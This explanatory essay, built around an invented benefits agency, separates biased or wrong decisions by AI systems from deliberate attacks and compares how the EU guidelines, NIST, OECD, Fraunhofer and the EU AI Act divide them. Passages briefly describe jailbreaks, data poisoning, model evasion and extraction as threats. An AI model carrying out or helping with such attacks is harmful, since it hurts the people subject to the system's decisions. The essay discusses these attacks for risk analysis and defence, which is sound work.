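# Separating internal harms from external attacks in the safety analysis of AI decision systems

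## Internal harms, external attacks and what a safety analysis is

An AI decision system is software with a learned or statistical model that makes, or strongly shapes, decisions about people, together with the rules and staff around it. Public agencies use such systems to check benefit claims, banks use them to grant or refuse loans, and employers use them to sort job applications. These systems can hurt people in two ways: their decisions can be wrong or unfair even when nobody has tampered with them, or somebody can attack them. Engineers usually treat wrong decisions as a safety problem and attacks as a security problem, but English speakers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. Chinese and Russian each have a single term for safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), as Qi, Huang and colleagues point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and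 Security* (2024).

A safety analysis is a structured study, before and during use, of how a system could cause unacceptable harm and what prevents it. The practice grew up around machinery and software whose failure can kill. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies its lessons to AI, including AI in public organisations, where experts do not yet agree on how to diagnose the hazards. The distinction between internal harms and external attacks matters because whoever commissions a safety analysis has to decide whether it covers wrong decisions, attacks or both, and that choice determines which harms anyone looks for.

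### An invented benefits agency

An imaginary agency pays housing benefit and receives a million claims a year. It has trained a model on its past fraud investigations to score each claim for the risk that it is false. If the score is above a certain level, the agency holds the payment until a caseworker has looked at the file. The AI decision system is the whole arrangement, including both the model and the rule about holding payments. The agency would do far less damage with the same model if it paid claims first and checked them later.

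The person affected is anyone who is the subject of the decision or bears its effects, whether or not they use the system. This includes the claimant (a citizen, since the decider is a public body), her children and perhaps her landlord, none of whom sees the software.

Suppose the agency's investigators used to look mostly at people with irregular wages, and so found most of their fraud there. The model has learned from this to treat irregular wages as a warning sign. As a result, the agency holds 4 in 100 valid claims from irregular earners and 1 in 100 from everybody else. This is an internal harm, meaning harm to people that comes from the system's own decisions when nobody has attacked it. The three-point difference is a group gap, a difference in error rate or outcome between groups of people subject to the same system. Nothing in the software has broken. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019),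 in *Assurance of System Safety*, make the same point with a mobile robot, which can kill somebody without any component failing if its designers gave it no way to stop early for moving obstacles.

An external attack is a deliberate act by an outsider to change or disable the system, or to extract something from it. An attacker might flood the agency's website until it stops working, submit thousands of made-up claims to reconstruct the scoring rule, or break in and alter genuine claims. If the agency stops paying people because their claims were altered, they suffer attack-caused harm, which is harm from decisions that an external attack has changed. This kind of harm belongs to both concerns, which is why they are often difficult to separate.

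Gaming is milder. A claimant hears that claims filed at night score higher, so she files hers at noon. She has changed what the system sees to get a better decision, without changing what the decision is meant to measure, which is whether her claim is true. Few people would call that an attack, but if everyone did it, the agency would lose any information it got from filing times.

Robustness also applies to both internal harms and external attacks. It is the ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs or conditions change, whether by chance or on purpose. The agency learns little from a supplier's promise of a "robust" model until the supplier specifies whether that means robust to a sudden rise in rents or to forged payslips.

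Analysts use different tools for internal harms and external attacks. A hazard analysis is the part of a safety analysis that starts from losses to people, such as a family losing its home, and works back to the system states and actions that lead to them. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what they could do. An analyst can complete a hazard analysis without considering attackers, or a threat model without considering harm to the people the system affects.

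### Two questions inside one distinction

The distinction between internal and external combines two questions. The first is whether the trouble began with an accident or a deliberate act, and the second is whether it harms people or the system. The answers can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| How it began | The people affected suffer | The system suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The model scores irregular earners too high, and the agency holds their valid claims. | A faulty update wipes a week of case files, and the agency restores them from a copy before any payment falls due. |
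| Deliberate act | An intruder alters valid claims, and the agency stops paying the people who made them. | A fraud ring sends thousands of made-up claims to work out the scoring rule, and no real claimant's payment changes. |

People who treat the matter as one question tend to see only two of these cells: accidents that hurt people and deliberate acts that hurt the system. Accidental damage to the system usually falls to the IT department, which is adequate unless the backup is missing too and payments stop. The bottom-left cell needs more care.

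Harm caused by an attack belongs in that cell, but it passes through the neighbouring cell first. Qi and colleagues describe how an adversary compromises some property of the system, which can (but need not) make the system behave abnormally, which can in turn damage the world around it. The initial failure is one of security, and the resulting damage falls within the scope of safety. In the agency, the intruder corrupts records, and the tenants then lose their money. A security team that restores the records within a day may reasonably close its case. But if the rent was due that morning, the tenants' losses still have to be dealt with, and it is not obvious whose job it is to tell them.

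Deliberate harm can also come from inside. For example, the agency's director might lower the threshold every December to hold more claims and keep spending within the year's budget, even though she knows that most of the additional claims are valid. She has the authority to set the threshold, and the system has not malfunctioned. This is an internal harm by the definition above, because nobody has attacked the system. An analyst who lists only possible errors will miss it, because the director acts deliberately.

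A caseworker who raises his neighbours' scores out of spite is also an insider, but he abuses his access, and security engineers have long planned for people like him. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, name malicious insiders among the adversaries that security must deal with. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, lists insiders as a source of security risk, alongside attackers, malware and supply chains. Qi and colleagues refer to "malicious external actors", but they also note that the company providing an AI service can itself act as an adversary, because it can read the server logs. A competent threat model will therefore include the spiteful caseworker but probably not the director, because access controls stop people from doing what the organisation has not authorised, and she grants the authorisation.

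Intention is often hard to determine. Qi and colleagues admit that their division between adversarial and non-adversarial situations has a grey area, which includes ordinary users who feed a system provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. A student who files an absurd claim to see what the agency's software does with it falls in that area too.

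### How engineers have drawn the line

An influential 1992 attempt by the computer scientists Burns, McDermid and Dobson sorted services by the degree of harm they can do, rather than by either of the two questions. In the wording that Gleirscher and Kugele reproduce, a service is safety-critical in a given context if its behaviour "could be sufficient to cause absolute harm to resources" for which the enterprise running it is responsible. It is security-critical if its behaviour could be sufficient to cause those resources "relative harm, but never sufficient to cause absolute harm".

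Neither definition mentions attackers. If losing one's home counts as absolute harm, the benefits software is safety-critical whether a biased model or an intruder stops the payment. The words "never sufficient" also make the two classes exclusive, so a service through which an attacker could do absolute harm is safety-critical and not security-critical. This is an odd result, because defending against intruders matters most in such services. The definitions also count only harm to what the enterprise is responsible for, so the agency could dispute whether an eviction by a landlord counts.

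*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) reviews competing definitions of "safety" and "security" in critical infrastructure protection, where engineers from several disciplines design one system together and misunderstandings waste time. It identifies the main distinctions behind these definitions, which are often implicit, and builds a framework to make them explicit. It then uses the framework to map the definitions used in the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks. The mapping exposed inconsistencies and overlaps between these sectors. The paper describes how the terms are used more than it prescribes what they should mean, so an engineer who changes sectors may need to ask what new colleagues mean by them.

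In a compact version of the distinction, which Zhao takes from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, safety concerns the harmful effects a system may have on its environment, and security concerns the harmful effects the environment may have on the system. Zhao grants that this is not a complete definition. It specifies what is harmed but not whether anyone intended the harm. A flood in the agency's server room, for example, is the environment harming the system, but no one would treat it as a job for a security analyst.

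Qi and colleagues treat what people protect and what they protect it from as separate dimensions. For the first, they contrast harm that a system might inflict on the external environment with harm to particular components or properties of the system, such as the integrity of its training data or the confidentiality of its records. For the second, they contrast unintended faults with adversaries who keep adapting.

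They use the contrast to clarify a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to ignore the restrictions its developer trained into it. Critics say there is no need to worry because the bomb-making advice jailbreaks produce is naive and impractical. A security researcher can reply that the restriction is a property of the system, so breaking it is a failure regardless of what results from it today. They can both be right. If an intruder gets past the benefits agency's login and leaves without touching a file, a security analyst would call that a serious failure even though a hazard analyst would have no loss to record.

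Lin and colleagues draw a simpler distinction, based only on intention. They define an AI system as safe if it avoids "unintended harmful outcomes" for people, institutions and the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define it as secure if it can "remain resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that confidential information stays secret, data and functions stay intact, and the service stays available to authorized users.

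Sending messages best illustrates the difference between internal harms and external attacks. Suppose a town hall transmits a tenant's income to the agency and noise on the line turns 340 into 840, so that she appears to earn too much and would lose her benefit. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message and attaches to it, will catch the error because the received message no longer matches the number. An attacker who alters the figure on purpose can cause the same harm and compute a new checksum to match. To protect the tenant from this, the town hall needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that the attacker does not have.

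These accounts differ in how they classify the case of the intruder who stops the tenants' payments. Under the 1992 definitions, it is a matter of safety because the loss is severe. Lin and colleagues consider it a security breach that leads to a safety failure, and Qi and colleagues agree with them on this point. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, treats harm as an accident or incident if nobody intended it and as a security event if somebody caused it intentionally and maliciously, so for him the case is entirely a security event.

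The director's December threshold is harder to classify. It fits neither of Lin and colleagues' definitions well, because she foresees the harm, which makes it hard to call "unintended", and she attacks nothing. They do place misuse of AI on the border between their two fields, but they mean misuse that exploits a flaw in the system or gets past its defences. Under Habli's rule, the classification depends on whether she is malicious, and she would say that she is prudent. The directional definition handles her case best because it doesn't depend on motives. It counts the threshold as a safety problem because the system harms the people around it.

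Researchers also disagree about what counts as harm, and for systems that decide about people this may matter more than the disagreement about intention. Safety engineers traditionally meant physical damage, and Gleirscher and Kugele still define hazards as risks of physical harm. Lin and colleagues include bias and unfair treatment in safety. Habli takes a middle position, defining AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and noting that some people now stretch harm to cover discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democratic institutions. He thinks such wrongs deserve systematic attention whether or not they are called safety issues, and he wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to have a say in what risk is acceptable.

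What analysts label as harm affects what they find. A hazard analysis begins with a list of losses, and any harm left off that list is also left out of every later step. At a benefits agency, an analyst who starts from physical injury will find almost nothing to analyse, while one who starts from the loss of a month's income will find a great deal.

Funders and regulators also treat safety and security separately. Qi and colleagues give the example of a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. The defence research agency DARPA ran a separate programme on defending AI against deception. US medical device makers already had to manage risks under a quality regulation, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration found it necessary to issue guidance so that they would also consider cybersecurity. Keyword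 counts are cruder evidence, since a document can discuss attacks under another name, but in one 2023 technical report on a large language model, Qi and colleagues found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times.

Liability may also differ, at least in the United States, where the law on AI is unsettled. Qi and colleagues think a company could be liable for the harm its model does if it installed no safeguards, but might not be if it followed best practice and users deliberately got around the safeguards.

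### Why the two risks are calculated differently

For accidental harm the usual estimate is a multiplication:

expected harm = number of decisions × probability of an error × severity of an error

Zhao traces this idea of risk, as a combination of probability and severity, to ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety into standards. For the benefits agency, suppose that a fifth of the million claims come from irregular earners and that nearly all claims are valid. With error rates of 4 in 100 for irregular earners and 1 in 100 for everyone else, the agency wrongly holds about 8,000 claims from each group. If each error costs a household 1,500 euros, the expected harm is 24 million euros a year. Irregular earners bear half of that harm but are only a fifth of claimants. This isn't visible in the total, so an analyst who cares about gaps between groups has to calculate the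 harm separately for each one.

The method depends on the past resembling the future. Qi and colleagues note that accidental risks are fairly stable once somebody has identified them, so that enough data will yield reasonable probabilities, apart from the occasional rare surprise. Attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. For attacks, therefore, analysts prefer the worst case:

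attack risk = the largest harm that any action within the attacker's reach would cause

A designer guarding against accidents tries to keep the average loss small across likely cases. A designer guarding against attackers plays a minimax game, choosing the design whose worst outcome is least bad. This also changes how people judge a defence. A measure that halves accidental errors is a success, but many security researchers consider a defence to have more or less failed if a single clever attack gets past it.

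A hypothetical flaw in the agency's software shows how much the two calculations can differ. Suppose that one combination of employer code and pay date makes the software count a wage twice, so that the claimant's income appears too high and she loses her benefit. The combination occurs by chance in one claim in a million. With a million claims a year, the agency should expect about one such error a year, at a cost of 1,500 euros. In about 37 years out of 100, there will be none. If the agency tests the software on 50,000 old claims before launch, it has about a 5 per cent chance of noticing the flaw.

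In the second story, an attacker who knows about the flaw breaks into an advice service that files claims for 5,000 tenants, and puts the combination into every claim. The agency, using the same software as before, makes 5,000 errors, and the tenants lose a total of 7.5 million euros.

Rushby (1993) explains in *Critical System Properties* that a mistake in software design is certain to cause a failure when the right combination of inputs occurs. The probability of failure therefore depends entirely on how often that combination occurs. An attacker who supplies it deliberately makes the failure certain. Qi and colleagues similarly describe a failure that chance would trigger one time in a million but that an attacker can trigger every time.

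Extra layers of protection have a related problem. Suppose a certain kind of mistake reaches a claimant only if the model makes it, an automatic cross-check misses it and a caseworker misses it too, and each of these happens one time in a hundred. If the three are independent, the mistake gets through once in a million claims. *Security and safety* (2012), a post on the blog of the software analysis toolset Frama-C, identifies this assumption of independence as the difference between the two fields. A security analysis cannot make the assumption, because under attack all the layers tend to fail together, when a clever person is trying to get through them.

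An attacker makes it untenable to assume that failures are independent, but the assumption is often doubtful for accidents too. Rushby reports experiments in which different teams wrote separate versions of the same program, and the versions failed together too often to ignore. He also describes a mechanism for authorising the release of certain weapons. It required many independent code sequences, and someone had calculated the probability of an accidental release at less than 2⁻⁴²⁹. Yet one faulty bit in the processor would have made every comparison succeed, without any attack.

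Experts disagree about whether probability has any place in security. The International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, a standard glossary for engineers, defines risk by probability and severity, as is usual in safety. The book chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* calls that definition misplaced for security, because probability has no proper place there. Rushby thought one could measure security probabilistically, as one measures reliability. Qi and colleagues say only that estimates from historical data are "less fruitful" for attacks. Their caution seems about right, because counting attempts is informative when they are numerous and similar, as with mass-produced scam emails, but a single determined intruder provides hardly any attempts to count.

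In the invented example, the attack on the advice service causes 5,000 times the harm of the yearly accident, so it adds more to the expected harm than the accident does if its probability in a given year exceeds 1 in 5,000. The agency has no records from which to judge whether the true probability is above or below that, and the probability would change overnight if somebody published the flaw. This uncertainty is awkward for regulation. Menon and Vidalis, two computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, observe that safety and cyber security in Britain work under very different regimes. Under the safety regime, an operator must reduce risk to "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". Gleirscher and Kugele describe such rules as requiring operators to reduce risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. To apply that test, an operator needs some idea of how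 much risk a measure removes.

Worst-case reasoning is useful only if there are limits on what the attacker can do. Otherwise, the worst case is always total ruin. A threat model establishes these limits. The figure of 5,000 is meaningful only because this intruder could reach a single advice service. Ordinary errors can also be a bigger problem than the worst attack. The agency wrongly holds 16,000 claims a year through such errors, compared with the 5,000 that the intruder spoiled.

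The two calculations also point to different repairs. If the agency redesigns its form so that the combination that triggers the error comes up by chance half as often, it can expect one accidental error every two years instead of every year, but the intruder still gets her 5,000. If it makes the software stop and call a caseworker after fifty claims from the same sender show the same pattern, the intruder gets only fifty, but one tenant a year still loses her benefit by accident.

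## The European guidelines of 2019: one requirement for attacks and for safety

Accidents and attacks call for different calculations and often for different repairs, but the best-known European framework, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), covers both under a single requirement, technical robustness and safety. A High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up in June 2018, wrote the guidelines. The group received more than 500 comments on its first draft and presented the final text in April 2019. It wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements to achieve this. Technical robustness and safety is the second. The others concern human control over the system, privacy and data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, the good of society and the environment, and accountability.

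The guidelines are voluntary, although the EU AI Act later regulated many of the same subjects. To help organisations apply the guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote a questionnaire they can use to assess their own systems. The group tested a first version in the second half of 2019 and published the final one as the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020).

### The four parts of the second requirement

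In the 2019 guidelines, technical robustness and safety has four parts: resilience to attack and security, fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. ALTAI keeps the four parts but moves fallback plans to the last one. The group introduces the requirement by calling for systems that "behave reliably and as intended while minimising unintentional and unexpected harm", including when their environment changes or when somebody interacts with them "in an adversarial manner". An attack is therefore one of several difficult conditions under which a system should keep working properly. This broad sense of robustness probably explains why the group saw no need for a separate requirement on security.

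Most of the questions on resilience to attack could come from an ordinary threat model. The group asks how exposed the system is, whether anyone has tried to break into it as a test, whether it has a cybersecurity certificate and how long it will receive security updates. It names three attacks. In data poisoning, the attacker manipulates the training data, for example by planting false records among the benefits agency's old fraud investigations. In model evasion, the attacker gets the classification he wants, as a fraud ring would by adjusting its made-up claims until they scored low. The group describes the third, model inversion, as inferring the model's parameters. Security researchers usually call that model extraction and use "inversion" for reconstructing training data from a model's outputs.

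Only the first question in this part is about the harm an attack could do. The organisation has to say whether the system could have damaging effects, for instance on "human or societal safety", in case of design or technical faults, defects, outages, attacks, misuse or malicious use. A hazard analyst would want to know this, but a single yes covers all of those causes, so an agency that answers yes has learned only that something could go wrong. To get a useful answer, it would have to consider each cause and each loss separately.

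The group also includes attacks in its questions on general safety, where it asks about malicious use again alongside design faults, technical faults and threats from the environment. It wants organisations to define levels of risk for each use, plan for faults (perhaps with a duplicate system) and decide when the system has changed enough to need a new review. Because malicious use comes up under both security and safety, a security team and a safety team could each reasonably assume that the other was dealing with it.

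The joint heading works best for fallback plans. The 2019 guidelines suggest that when a system has problems, it could switch from a statistical procedure to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before continuing. In ALTAI, the group asks for tested plans for errors "of whatever origin". If the agency goes back to paying claims first and checking them later whenever its scores look abnormal, tenants get their rent money whether the cause was a bad update or an intruder.

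Accuracy is the part of the requirement most closely related to wrongful decisions. The group asks whether low accuracy could have damaging consequences and whether the data represent the environment in which the system will work. A footnote warns that accuracy may be the wrong measure and suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives. Even that may not be enough, because an overall rate can hide a higher rate for one group. The agency wrongly holds 16,000 of about a million valid claims, so it can truthfully report a false positive rate of 1.6 per cent, although the rate for irregular earners is 4 per cent.

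The group also asks whether the system's own operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind it. This question applies to the agency, which investigates more people with irregular incomes because they score high, finds more fraud among them because it investigates more of them, and then trains its next model on the results.

Reliability and reproducibility concern whether the system keeps behaving as intended and whether others can get the same result under the same conditions. The agency's model does well here because it holds 4 in 100 valid claims from irregular earners this month and will hold the same share next month.

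Under this requirement, developers using the trial version of the list had to estimate the effects of a failure in which the system gave wrong results, became unavailable or gave socially unacceptable results, such as discrimination. The final version has no question about discrimination under this requirement, so a team that works only on technical robustness and safety can finish its share without considering discrimination.

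### Where a discriminatory decision goes

Some of the questions about discrimination come before the seven requirements. The High-Level Expert Group on AI tells organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment first, and the assessment's sample questions start with discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, property, disability and age. The grounds do not include irregular wages, although the group says its list is not exhaustive.

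Discrimination belongs mainly to the fifth requirement, on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The group wants organisations to test for specific groups, consider more than one definition of fairness, ask the affected communities which is right, and measure the result. Answering these questions would reveal the agency's three-point gap, if somebody thinks of irregular earners as a group. One of the most useful questions, whether some groups might suffer disproportionately from the system's outcomes, is oddly placed under accessibility and universal design, alongside screen readers, so a team with no accessibility problem might skip it.

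The guidelines place other aspects of a wrongful decision under other requirements. Human oversight covers staff who rely too much on the software, and the "stop button" that lets them halt it. Societal well-being covers people affected only indirectly, such as the tenant's landlord. Accountability covers independent audits and redress for people the system has harmed.

Transparency should give the tenant a reason for the decision, but the questions don't match that purpose. The group says in its introduction that people directly and indirectly affected must understand a decision so that they can contest it. It then asks whether the organisation explained the decision to "the users". At the agency, the users are caseworkers, and elsewhere in the list the group calls the people a system decides about "subjects". The agency could therefore answer yes after briefing its caseworkers, even if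 the tenant still didn't know why her payment had stopped.

### Who owns the problem

The group does not assign any of these questions to a particular person. It recommends a multidisciplinary team with members such as designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-end staff, legal or compliance officers, and management. Its examples don't include a security specialist or anyone subject to the system's decisions, although the group separately advises organisations to consult people the system may affect.

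Suppose the agency divides the list by expertise, as most organisations probably would. The data scientist reports the error rate of 1.6 per cent. The security engineer hires testers, who fail to break in. The legal officer finds no difference in outcomes by sex or ethnic origin, and the head of the claims department confirms that a caseworker looks at every file the model flags. All of these answers are true, but the agency still wrongly holds 8,000 claims from irregular earners each year. Much of the damage comes from the rule that stops payments until the caseworker has looked at the file, and nobody's questions cover that rule.

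The accountability requirement offers some ways to catch such a case. The group suggests an ethics review board and a process for documenting conflicts between requirements. It also asks for a single channel through which suppliers, users, subjects and workers can report "potential vulnerabilities, risks or biases". Reports of security holes and of unfair patterns would then reach the same person, but this would help the tenants only if that person had the authority to change the payment rule as well as the software.

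### How other frameworks divide the same harms

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" separately among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment" under defined conditions. A secure system protects confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. A resilient system can withstand unexpected adverse events, which need not be attacks.

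Wrongful decisions fall under two further NIST characteristics. The first, "valid and reliable", covers errors. NIST mentions false positives here and says that measurements may include separate results for different segments of the data. The second, "fair, with harmful bias managed", covers unfair patterns. NIST distinguishes systemic, computational and human-cognitive bias, and notes that each can arise without discriminatory intent. The benefits agency could have all three: investigators who habitually look at irregular earners, a model trained on that unrepresentative sample, and caseworkers who read a file more suspiciously because the score is high.

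This division may change, because NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), an unofficial guide for compliance staff, attributes the revision to the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 and reports that NIST had not published version 1.1 by March 2026. Under the plan, NIST is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That could affect the fairness characteristic, which NIST currently describes as including "concerns for equality and equity". The separation of safety from security seems more likely to last, since NIST is building a new profile for critical infrastructure around the existing characteristics.

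The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Its *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* covers both accidents and attacks. Under this principle, systems should work appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions", and people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing "undue harm". Wrongly stopping someone's benefits could count as undue harm, but the OECD covers fairness under a different principle, along with human rights and privacy.

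*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, gives auditors more detail. It first appeared in German in 2021 and divides trustworthiness into six dimensions. Safety and security form one dimension (German has a single word, *Sicherheit*, for both), while fairness and reliability are separate. For each dimension, the auditor works out how much protection the application needs, analyses the risks, sets criteria and examines the measures taken. Finally, the auditor assesses the application across all the dimensions.

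| Framework | Attacks | Accidents | Wrongful or unfair decisions | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines and ALTAI | Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Errors under accuracy, within the same requirement; discrimination under fairness; remedies under oversight and accountability | Guidelines 2019, ALTAI 2020 |
| NIST framework | Secure and resilient | Safe; also valid and reliable | Errors under valid and reliable; unfairness under fair | 1.0 of 2023, under revision |
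| OECD principles | Robustness, security and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | 2019, revised 2024 |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Safety and security | Safety and security; disturbed inputs under reliability | Errors under reliability; unfairness under fairness | German 2021, English 2023 |

Only the NIST framework separates accidents from attacks; the others group them together. All of the frameworks list unfair decisions separately from attacks. None of the headings prompts an analyst to check whether an attack could make a system's decisions less fair, for example by poisoning data so that only one group's scores rise.

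Researchers reviewing the field don't agree on one grouping either. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) surveyed 183 publications for *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* and paired robustness with accuracy and security with privacy. They gave safety no heading of its own and treated it as underlying the rest.

### One owner or two

The main argument for joining safety and security is that attacks can hurt people. In the handbook entry *Safety and Robustness*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues separate safety from security by intention, as Lin and colleagues do. They add that research on adversarial attacks and data poisoning has made the distinction less clear, and that protecting the environment from a system also requires protecting the system from its environment. The OECD gives the example of connected cars and home appliances, which poor digital security can make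 unsafe.

A single owner would also keep the case of the altered records open until the tenants had their money.

The argument for separating the two is that they require different skills and different evidence. A penetration tester knows how to get past a login but has no special competence to judge whether wrongly holding 4 in 100 claims is acceptable. Kowald and colleagues observe that technical requirements such as robustness can often be assessed with established metrics, whereas human-centred ones also require ethical, legal and cultural judgement. Under a joint heading, an organisation may treat the evidence that is easier to get as sufficient for both. For example, a supplier could cite a cybersecurity certificate as evidence of technical robustness and safety without ever having examined how its system's errors affect people.

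Security also has its own guidance. According to the National Law Review, NIST has published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the structure of its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Engineers who already use that framework can extend it to AI without first learning to measure fairness.

NIST recognises that separation has drawbacks. It lists "highly secure but unfair systems" among the undesirable outcomes and warns that dealing with each characteristic individually will not make a system trustworthy. But it leaves organisations to work out the trade-offs themselves. According to its plans for the framework, NIST still intends to develop guidance on them.

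Fallback plans show why neither arrangement is enough by itself. Paying first and checking later protects tenants from errors of any origin, so a safety analyst would favor it. A security analyst would notice that a fraud ring could deliberately make the scores look abnormal, so that the agency paid its made-up claims without checking them first. The agency might then limit the fallback to claimants it has already verified. Finding that answer takes both kinds of expertise, and one person responsible for the result to make sure both analysts are consulted. Separate tests with a common owner therefore seem better than either a single joint assessment or two independent ones.

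### Whether an unfair decision is a safety matter

Whether this common owner should also be responsible for unfair decisions depends partly on what "safety" means. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that its meaning has expanded. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children against somebody weaker. The concept then widened vertically, to milder cases such as single acts, and horizontally, to new kinds of cases such as bullying among adults at work.

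Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, which is concerned with harm to human health, property or the environment. Health here covers bodily damage and severe psychological injury. They chose this baseline because much AI safety research descends from it, industrial standards use it and engineers broadly agree on it. Relative to this baseline, the meaning of safety has expanded vertically to include emotional well-being and horizontally to include existential risk and systemic injustice. Their examples of injustice include biased decisions on jobs and loans. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety.

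Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress, although "creep" sounds like a complaint. They think it can make risk management more complete and push developers to specify which harms they have dealt with. They also report objections that it has gone too far. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that a 2023 summit declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety regulator also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Another risk is "safetywashing", in which a developer presents general improvements in a model as progress on safety.

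Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe take the opposite approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023). They studied real incidents and found that the field's usual vocabulary, in which accidents are departures from what a designer intended, covered only some of what went wrong. They call for a wider, sociotechnical framing that includes the organisation and the setting in the explanation. On this view, the agency's rule about holding payments belongs in a safety analysis as much as its model does.

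The two positions are partly compatible, because Raji and Dobbe's argument is mainly about where failures come from, while the concern about concept creep is about which harms count. An analyst could keep to the narrow list of harms and still look for their causes in rules, staffing and deadlines. For example, a tenant who loses her home because a valid payment stopped has suffered a harm that even a fairly strict safety engineer might recognise, and the cause lies largely in how the agency is organised.

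The group gap is a harder case, because reducing harm and reducing inequality can conflict. Suppose the agency improves its model only for people with regular wages, so that it wrongly holds 1 in 200 of their claims instead of 1 in 100. The total number of wrongful holds falls from 16,000 to 12,000 a year, but the gap widens from 3 points to 3.5. The agency could also close the gap by wrongly holding regular earners' claims as often as irregular earners' claims, but the total would then rise to 40,000. An analyst who looked at only one of these measures could therefore approve a change that makes the other worse.

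Fearnley and Habli note that even an imperfect boundary between safety and ethics can help organisations allocate responsibility. If the agency draws the boundary narrowly, its safety analyst can legitimately leave the gap out, but the agency must name somebody else to handle it. If the agency draws the boundary widely, the analyst must report the gap alongside the total, because adding the two would hide the choice between them.

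## The EU AI Act: separate duties for harm to people and for cybersecurity

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, turned much of what the 2019 guidelines recommended into binding duties. Many of its strictest rules concern high-risk systems, which include those used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. For high-risk systems, the Act covers harm to people and resistance to attack in different articles. It assigns some duties to the organisation that supplies the system and others to the one that uses it.

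*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A benefits agency that builds and uses its own system is both a provider and a deployer.

### What providers and deployers must do

Under Article 9, a provider must manage risks throughout the system's life. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" when people use the system as intended. It must then evaluate the risks under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, add any found after launch, and take measures against them. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Before launch, it must also test the system against metrics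 and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

The risk management that Article 9 requires is close to a hazard analysis, because it starts from harm to people. It lists fundamental rights beside safety, so the provider has to deal with unfair decisions whether or not they count as a safety matter. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If an agency's rule is to stop payments while a caseworker reads the file, the provider can do little more than warn against it.

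Article 15 also requires the provider to make the system accurate enough for its purpose and to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. It must also withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The attacks listed include data poisoning, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err) and attacks on confidentiality.

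Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. This can happen without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such loops as one way the data a model receives in use can drift from its training data. The duty applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after launch. An agency that retrains its model every January on the previous year's investigations has a feedback loop, but its supplier could argue that the duty doesn't apply because the model doesn't learn between retrainings.

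Deployers have fewer duties. Under Article 26, they must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

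Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, which groups this is likely to affect, what specific harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator. The Act includes private companies because they too provide services such as housing and healthcare, as Recital 96 in its preamble explains.

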